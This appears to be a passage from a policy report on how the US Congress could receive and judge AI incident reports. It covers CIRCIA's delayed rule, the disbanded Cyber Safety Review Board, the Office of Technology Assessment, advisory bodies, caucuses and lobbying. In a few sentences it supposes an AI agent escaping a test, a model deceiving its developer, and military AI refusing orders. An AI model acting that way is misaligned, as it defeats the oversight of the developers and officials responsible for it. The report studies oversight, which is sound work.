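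None of these duties is in force yet, because they take effect only once CISA issues a regulation. Congress told CISA to propose the regulation by March 2024 and finish it within another 18 months, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and then its own target of May 2026. It also missed its next target, September 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect early in 2027, almost five years after the law passed, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

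The rule's breadth is one reason for the delay. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other reporting rules. CISA planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but postponed them until June because the Department of Homeland Security's funding had lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part.

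Congress's own information depends on the same regulation. Within 60 days of the rule taking effect, and every month after, CISA must brief the party leaders of both chambers and the two homeland security committees. The briefings must cover the number of reports and any trends, and may include a classified part. CISA must also tell Congress each year how often it has used subpoenas to get information from companies. It need not describe any one company's incident. Monthly totals would still be more frequent than the yearly totals in the FRONTIER Act, but the briefings have not started.

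Moran's bill is more exposed to this kind of delay than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act sets its triggers and 72-hour deadline in the bill itself, so its core duty depends less on later rules. Under Moran's bill, reporting would not begin until the Secretary designates models, and CISA's record suggests that the Secretary may miss the bill's 180-day deadline for doing so. Drafters could add default thresholds that apply if that happens.

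Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which lacks a rule on keeping raw incident logs, CISA's proposal would require companies to keep records related to a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Congress learns from a notice that an incident has happened, but a committee may need months of investigation to learn why. From 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts, investigated the causes of major cyber incidents and published its findings.

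The board's report on Microsoft, released in April 2024, shows how such an inquiry can help legislators: they could ask the company about specific failures that investigators had already established. Chinese hackers had broken into the email accounts of senior US officials the previous summer. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft. In June the House Homeland Security Committee questioned the company's president, Brad Smith, about the findings, and he accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

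The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into at least nine US telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. In a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the department gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and also ended the memberships of several other advisory committees. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argues that the decision derailed the investigation. Four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). As far as public accounts show, it has not done so.

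Critics had already faulted the board because it could not compel companies to provide evidence and because some of its private members worked for firms that might compete with the company under review. Neither problem required the department to stop an investigation halfway. The department could do so because the board, like CAISI today, had no founding statute.

### How often mandated reports arrive

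Each year the Clerk of the House publishes a list of the reports that federal law requires officials to send to Congress. The 2014 list contained more than 4,000 reports, but it doesn't show whether they were delivered. As far as public records show, nobody publishes a government-wide figure for how many reports arrive late or never, so the evidence consists mostly of individual cases and audits such as the FDIC's.

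The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of global catastrophic risk was about ten months late. More recently, Tulsi Gabbard set up a task force as Director of National Intelligence, with the stated aim of removing political bias from the intelligence agencies. In December 2025 Congress required her to report on its leadership, staffing and hiring by the end of January. Her office missed the deadline, and in February she said she had ended the task force (Barron 2026, *Gabbard Ends Task Force Aimed at Rooting Out Politicization in Intelligence*). Gabbard said it had always been temporary, and a spokesperson promised that Congress would still get the information. But legislators could no longer use it to decide whether the task force should continue.

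Late reports make the news more often than punctual ones, so these cases cannot show how common late reporting is. The NRC has produced annual reports for decades, which suggests that a reporting duty lasts longer when a permanent office is responsible for it and has a fixed format and a database to draw on. The task force's report was required only once and covered a politically sensitive subject, and Gabbard's office had little interest in writing it.

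In December 2022, Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act to make such reports easier to track. Agencies must send most mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office between 30 and 60 days after giving them to Congress, and the office publishes them on a free website. Agencies may remove information that they could withhold under FOIA. As far as practicable, the office must also list reports that agencies have failed to submit.

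Before the law, a reader who wanted an old report often had to know which committee had received it and hope the committee had kept a copy. The website makes it easier to compare reports from one year to the next. It is less clear whether the law has made agencies more punctual, because nobody has a reliable count from before 2022. The law also does little for spoken briefings, which leave no document to publish. A committee that accepts a telephone call in place of a written AI incident notice would give up the check that publication provides.

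### Signs that a duty is failing

Committee staff can look for four signs without access to secret or commercial information. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a failure.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dates | Days between the legal deadline and delivery | Investigators were still correcting basic facts |
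| Repeated text | Share of the findings copied from the previous report | Little changed during the year |
| No incidents, despite press coverage | Reported incidents missing from the official list | The incidents fell outside the legal definition |
| A narrower definition | The previous year's incidents, counted under both definitions | The old definition caught trivial cases |

Staff measuring missed dates should record every step, since a single total can hide the cause of a delay. The Curium event took 434 days to appear in the annual report, but the company was responsible for only one of those days. In Australia's Medicare case, much of the delay came from OpenAI. Committees would need to press different people in the two cases.

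Reports can repeat text for good reasons. The NRC prints the same headings and criteria every year, which helps readers compare reports. Its two entries on the Dallas hospital give almost identical causes and remedies because the same software fault affected both patients. Staff should therefore compare only the findings. If a centre described emerging AI capabilities in the same words two years running, while developers had released several new generations of models, that would strongly suggest that nobody had updated the assessment.

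Outsiders can most easily notice a problem with official reporting when an incident is missing. OMB counted no major incidents in fiscal year 2018. During that year, the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of sensitive data on undersea warfare from a US Navy contractor. The data was on the contractor's own network, which may explain why the count omits the theft, but someone reading only the total would not have learned of it.

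The NRC deals with this sensibly. Its annual *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* has an appendix for events that miss the formal criteria but that Congress or the public see as serious, or that have received significant media coverage. The appendix was empty in 2025. In an AI report, a similar appendix could explain why the Hugging Face breach did or did not count as a critical safety incident. The commission chooses what to include, so how much an empty appendix should reassure readers depends on the quality of its judgement.

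Changes in definition are harder to judge. In 2015 OMB's guidance used 10,000 affected records or users as one criterion for a major incident. By January 2017, within a year of the FDIC's late notice, OMB had set the automatic threshold for breaches of personal information at 100,000 people, though smaller breaches could still qualify if they were likely to cause demonstrable harm. There is no public evidence that OMB made the change because of the FDIC case, and the old threshold may have included many unimportant breaches. But the change made it easier for an incident of the same size not to be classed as major.

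The NRC revised its medical criteria in August 2025 and applied the new version to the whole fiscal year. The number of medical events fell from seven to four, which could be due to the revision or to chance. The revision does not look like a reaction to an embarrassing event, because it had been under discussion since 2021 and the NRC had invited public comments in 2023. The NRC could remove most of the doubt about why the number fell by counting one year's events under both versions. An AI law could require the centre to do this whenever it changes a definition.

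### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC usually knows who holds dangerous material. Users are licensed by the commission or by one of 40 states it has agreements with, and inspectors can visit them. CAISI has no list of everyone running a powerful model, and nobody could compile one once a developer releases the weights for download.

A stolen radioactive source is also easier to notice than a stolen model. In February 2025 a worker for an inspection company in North Carolina left a radiography device in a vehicle overnight and found it gone the next morning. The device has not been recovered, but its iridium source loses half its radioactivity about every 74 days, so after a year only about 3% remains. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. The copy becomes less valuable as better models appear, but it keeps all its capabilities.

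Radiation safety also has agreed units of harm. Two organisations may disagree about a worker's dose, as Curium and the NRC did, but they agree on what a millisievert is and roughly what a given dose does to the body. There is no comparable unit for a model's attempt to deceive its developer. Officials could count such attempts, but one might be a harmless oddity in a test and another the start of a serious loss of control. An AI law will have to rely more on judgement, so it matters more that someone outside the centre reviews the cases officials leave out.

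The NRC also has about fifty years of reports, so a committee that sees nine events in one year can compare that count with earlier years, making some allowance for changes in the criteria. If an AI centre reported nine incidents in its first year, nobody could say whether that was high or low. After ten years, the models and their uses would probably have changed so much that the early figures would be of little use as a baseline.

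Cybersecurity is a closer match, since intruders hide and the victim may discover a breach months later. But the 2014 act mostly covers government agencies reporting on their own systems, and OMB can give them orders. A developer reporting an AI incident is a private company with competitors and investors to consider. CIRCIA would provide better evidence about how private companies behave under a 72-hour rule, but only once the rule has been in force for some time.

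## Whether legislators can use what they are told

Even a prompt, accurate notice is useful only if its reader can judge it. When a government centre reports that an AI agent escaped a test, someone on the committee has to know whether that is a routine fault or a warning, what the official left out, and what Congress could do. Few members have technical backgrounds, so they depend on their staff and on the agencies that advise Congress.

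In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government, reviewed the scientific advice available to Congress at Congress's request. It found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The number of hearings, where members and staff learn about a subject, fell by 63% between the Congress of 1979–80 and that of 2015–16.

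### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it relied on the executive branch for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained during the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, who often came to Congress to promote their own programmes. Legislators would face a similar imbalance if CAISI's staff were the only people who could explain its reports.

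A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policy and appointed its director. The chair of any committee could request a study, including on behalf of the senior minority member. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board. OTA's staff wrote the studies with help from contractors and advisory panels, and outside experts reviewed the drafts. The reports described options and their likely effects but did not recommend any option.

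The budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for its last decade, and contractors brought the total to around 200. Its final budget was worth about $37 million in 2019 dollars, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, or about 6% of what the Government Accountability Office received in 2019. Over two decades OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

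#### Two studies

In March 1983 President Reagan told agencies to make wider use of lie detectors when investigating leaks. OTA reviewed the research for a House committee and published its findings that November. It found some evidence that lie detectors worked in investigations of specific crimes, but little to justify using them to screen large numbers of people. Members cited the study in later debates, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the machines.

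Another study, of Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles (the Strategic Defense Initiative), caused a lasting dispute. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Defense Secretary, concluded in a 1984 paper for OTA that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to base policy on. Experts from the government's missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it.

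The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that those three analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence. It praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused at least one of its divisions of trying to discredit the programme. Heritage was especially concerned about studies that OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed. The lesson for an alarming assessment of AI is that both parties are more likely to accept the findings if both asked for the study before anyone knew the answer.

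#### Why Congress closed it

Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, largely because of their scope and outside reviews. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that too many had arrived after Congress had decided. Defenders replied that OTA also informed members through testimony, briefings and short memoranda. The lie detector study appeared within eight months of Reagan's directive. A slow report can still be useful if the decision is also slow. The missile defence programme ran for years, so Congress had many chances to use a late study of it.

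The charge of duplication mattered more in the debate over closing OTA. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, told colleagues that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and GAO could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with members' requests.

Later events mostly support Inouye. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, seven years after Congress closed OTA, and had published only 16 by April 2020. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level.

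Neither charge explains why Congress acted in 1995. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that critics had raised very similar concerns before OTA existed. By 1995, however, Republicans had won control of Congress after promising to cut its staff, and many of them thought OTA had a liberal bias. The House voted to transfer OTA's work to CRS, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that this would harm CRS, and the final act funded only OTA's closure.

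Congress never repealed OTA's founding statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about whether OTA's model worked and whether it suits Congress now.

### Successors and European counterparts

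| Body | Who directs it | Usual speed | Access to secrets | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | Board with equal numbers from each party | 18 months or more for a full report | Yes, for some studies | Closed before today's AI systems |
| GAO's technology team | Comptroller General | A year or more for a full assessment | Yes, through cleared staff | Assessments of generative AI, 2024–2025 |
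| CRS | Its director, within the Library of Congress | Hours or days for a question, longer for a report | Limited | Reviews of AI laws and bills |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Board of members of both Houses and outside experts | Months for a short note | None routinely | Note on AI policy, 2024 |
| European Parliament's technology panel | Members of the parliament | Months, through contractors | None routinely | Introduction to AI, 2020 |

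GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019 with 49 staff and plans to grow to as many as 140. Unlike OTA, the team can combine technical work with GAO's right to inspect agency records, but that right does not extend to AI companies. In an April 2025 assessment, GAO found that AI companies were generally not reporting details of their energy and water use. If GAO cannot get those figures, it is unlikely to get a developer's incident logs without a new law.

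CRS is the fastest of these bodies. It answers any member's questions in confidence, even those of a junior member whom no agency would brief. An analyst could explain within hours what model weights are and what powers a committee has after they are stolen. But CRS works mostly from published sources, so the analyst would usually know no more about the theft than the member did.

The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began work in 1989, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its best-known products are notes of about four pages. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many of these notes, and outside experts review them. In January 2024 POST published one on the policy implications of AI. Notes this short avoid much of the criticism that OTA was slow, but they summarise existing research and could not settle a dispute about whether a particular model is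 dangerous.

The European Parliament's panel, which dates from 1987, is closer to OTA's model. Its members choose the subjects, and outside researchers do most of the studies under the supervision of parliamentary staff. In June 2020 it published a long introduction to AI, so members had a common explanation of the technology before they negotiated the EU's AI Act. However, the introduction came out more than two years before ChatGPT and would have aged quickly.

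All these offices depend on the politicians they advise, or on those who fund them. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, though the final act did not do so. The same year President Trump dismissed the head of the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. An adviser who delivers an unwelcome finding about AI would have some reason to fear that their office could lose its funding, as OTA did.

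Secrecy also limits all of them. OTA handled classified material, but the published version of its 1988 report on missile defence omitted several chapters that remained classified. GAO is the best placed of the current bodies to examine a classified annex about a dangerous model, because many of its staff have security clearances.

These offices, except for CRS, are better suited to explaining an ongoing risk than an incident. NAPA recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office to help committees recruit technical staff. Its interviewees also wanted a "standing roster of experts", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Such a roster would be useful after an AI incident, especially if some of the experts already had security clearances and had declared any payments from developers.

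### Research on how politicians use evidence

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 US congressional offices either to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a control group. Afterwards, offices in the programme placed more value on research for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used more of it. The experiment does not show that those bills were better, but it suggests that CAISI's experts should get to know committee staff before an incident occurs.

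Adam Zelizer tested briefings more directly in a field experiment published in 2018. In one US state legislature, staff briefed randomly chosen members on particular bills, and the briefed members were more likely to cosponsor those bills.

In a 2021 study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. The mayors could act on the advice without waiting for a vote, and the policy was cheap and simple. Few people would have a political reason to oppose it.

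Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians data on the performance of public and private service providers. The politicians tended to misread the data when it contradicted their views on privatisation. The researchers had expected more evidence to correct this, but politicians who received more evidence relied even more on their existing views.

A request to make a developer preserve its logs resembles the Brazilian case. It is specific and would cost little, so legislators of either party could agree to it. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is closer to the Danish case, because legislators are likely to have firm opinions about it already. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Danish results suggest that a longer report will not win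 over members who agree with him. None of these experiments involved secret information or an emergency, so they are only a rough guide.

### Congress's arrangements in late 2026

Members have mostly learned about AI risk at informal meetings, such as the private briefing that Bernie Sanders arranged in September. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an earlier meeting, an April roundtable where a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives, academics and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about military AI refusing orders. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, and Eli Crane asked whether humanity might be "engineering our own destruction".

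The members were interested, but they used the time to raise a dozen subjects. An official who briefs the same group about one incident will need to bring a specific decision for them to make.

#### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. It has 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Eight of the 29 are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the number of Republican founding members notable because the White House has steadfastly opposed regulating AI.

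The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members and staff after a serious incident. It will also endorse bills, connect offices with outside experts and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute.

A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators. Under House rules it has no separate legal identity and works through its members' existing staff, with limited exceptions. It can invite a company to explain an incident, but the company can refuse without legal consequence. A committee usually has the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. Its chair controls the agenda and decides which bills reach a vote, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

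| | Caucus | Standing committee | Select or joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets evidence | By invitation | By invitation or subpoena | By subpoena, if its founding resolution allows |
| What it can do with a bill | Endorse it | Amend it and send it to the floor | Often only recommend it |
| Staff | Mostly its members' own | Its own professional staff | Whatever the resolution provides |
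| Who joins | Anyone interested | Members whom the parties assign | Members whom the leaders choose |

The caucus does have some advantages. House committees normally have to give a week's notice of a hearing, whereas the caucus could arrange a call the same day. Its members include Jim Himes and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrats on the Intelligence and Science committees, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. If a company refused to answer the caucus, those members could ask a committee to take up the matter. But Himes could not tell the caucus anything secret he had learned on the Intelligence Committee.

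Caucuses may also hear only one side. Pramila Jayapal, who co-chairs the Monopoly Busters Caucus, held her own hearing on AI and surveillance. The four witnesses named in News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI* were a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, a mother whose son died after following advice from ChatGPT, and representatives of two groups critical of the industry. Such witnesses can reveal what a company would rather hide, but they cannot hand over its internal records.

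A committee's subpoena does not guarantee that the executive branch will cooperate. According to The Rio Times, on 9 November the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, that his planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

Committees also have many other subjects to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a list of inquiries that lawmakers have promised. Its entries from late November include Google's treatment of schools that disable AI for their students, Nvidia's chips in China and the government's surveillance technology. A notice about an AI incident in January would compete with these for staff time.

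#### Proposals for an AI committee

Solender reports that Ted Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. He and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, discussed the idea with Hakeem Jeffries in September, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed something similar for the Senate, according to Hindustan Times. Others favour a joint committee of both chambers.

A dedicated committee would let a few members and staff build up expertise, as the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act does. The House briefly had something similar in 2024, when a bipartisan task force under Obernolte and Lieu spent most of the year hearing from experts. It published its findings that December. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* argued that the task force had built a shared understanding across parties and committees, which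 would fade unless the House made the group permanent.

Beyer had served on the bipartisan House AI task force, which gave members of both parties a source of shared knowledge. In June 2025 he said that members of both parties were encouraging Speaker Mike Johnson to create a successor, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports that Johnson declined, and that Jeffries set up a commission of House Democrats instead in December 2025.

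The case against a new committee is that Congress has tried special groups on AI before, and they produced road maps but little legislation. A new committee would also often need help from incoming committee leaders to pass a bill, and those leaders want to protect their own jurisdictions. Hiring two or three technical experts for each existing committee would be cheaper and would put the knowledge closer to the people who write the laws, but it would do less to bring the committees together.

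### When companies and campaigners do the briefing

If government briefings lack detail or come late, legislators will learn about AI from others. Johnson has said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, and that any regulation needs to be a partnership with the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Developers do know their models best, but they also benefit if legislators conclude that a problem is under control.

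Companies and investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. The Lever, a news site, reported that figure in an investigation that appears in Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. The Lever also found that the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received unusually large support from funds, executives and investors linked to AI. Four of the five are founding members of the new caucus.

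Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so donations do not show that these members will repeat what companies tell them. Josh Gottheimer, one of the four, has the backing of Leading the Future but has since introduced a bill that would require developers to let the government test their models. Still, members who rely on companies for both money and information may find it harder to doubt what those companies tell them.

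Campaign groups have their own aims. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that in November more than 50 of them asked Democratic leaders to give key committee chairs only to lawmakers who support binding AI rules and refuse money from the industry's political funds. A group that campaigns for strict rules has reason to describe an incident in the most alarming way. It also usually learns of the incident from the press or a company statement, so it may know little more than the legislators it briefs.

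One reply is that legislators are safer with several rival briefers than with one official briefer. If CAISI's director played down a danger to please the White House, a campaign group could object, and if the group exaggerated, a company could correct it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision by listening to biased informants, provided that someone with access to each important fact has an interest in revealing it and that the decision-maker can verify what the informants say.

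Rival briefers can often bring to light the effects of a proposed law, because companies, unions and researchers can all study them. They can seldom do this for an incident inside a laboratory, because they can't reveal a theft, for example, if only the developer knows of it. Hugging Face could disclose July's attack because it was the victim, but if an unreleased model deceives its own developer, there may be no outside victim to report it.

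Competition also works poorly if each side talks mainly to its allies. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their goals. If so, sceptical members hear from the industry, worried members hear from campaigners, and both groups become more certain. The Danish experiment is consistent with this.

Rival briefers are therefore most useful when they argue about the same facts. A compulsory incident report could supply those facts, and the government centre could check them. A committee could then question the developer, an outside critic and the centre's director in the same session, in private if necessary. It could ask each what the others had left out, and set the director a deadline for checking any disputed facts.
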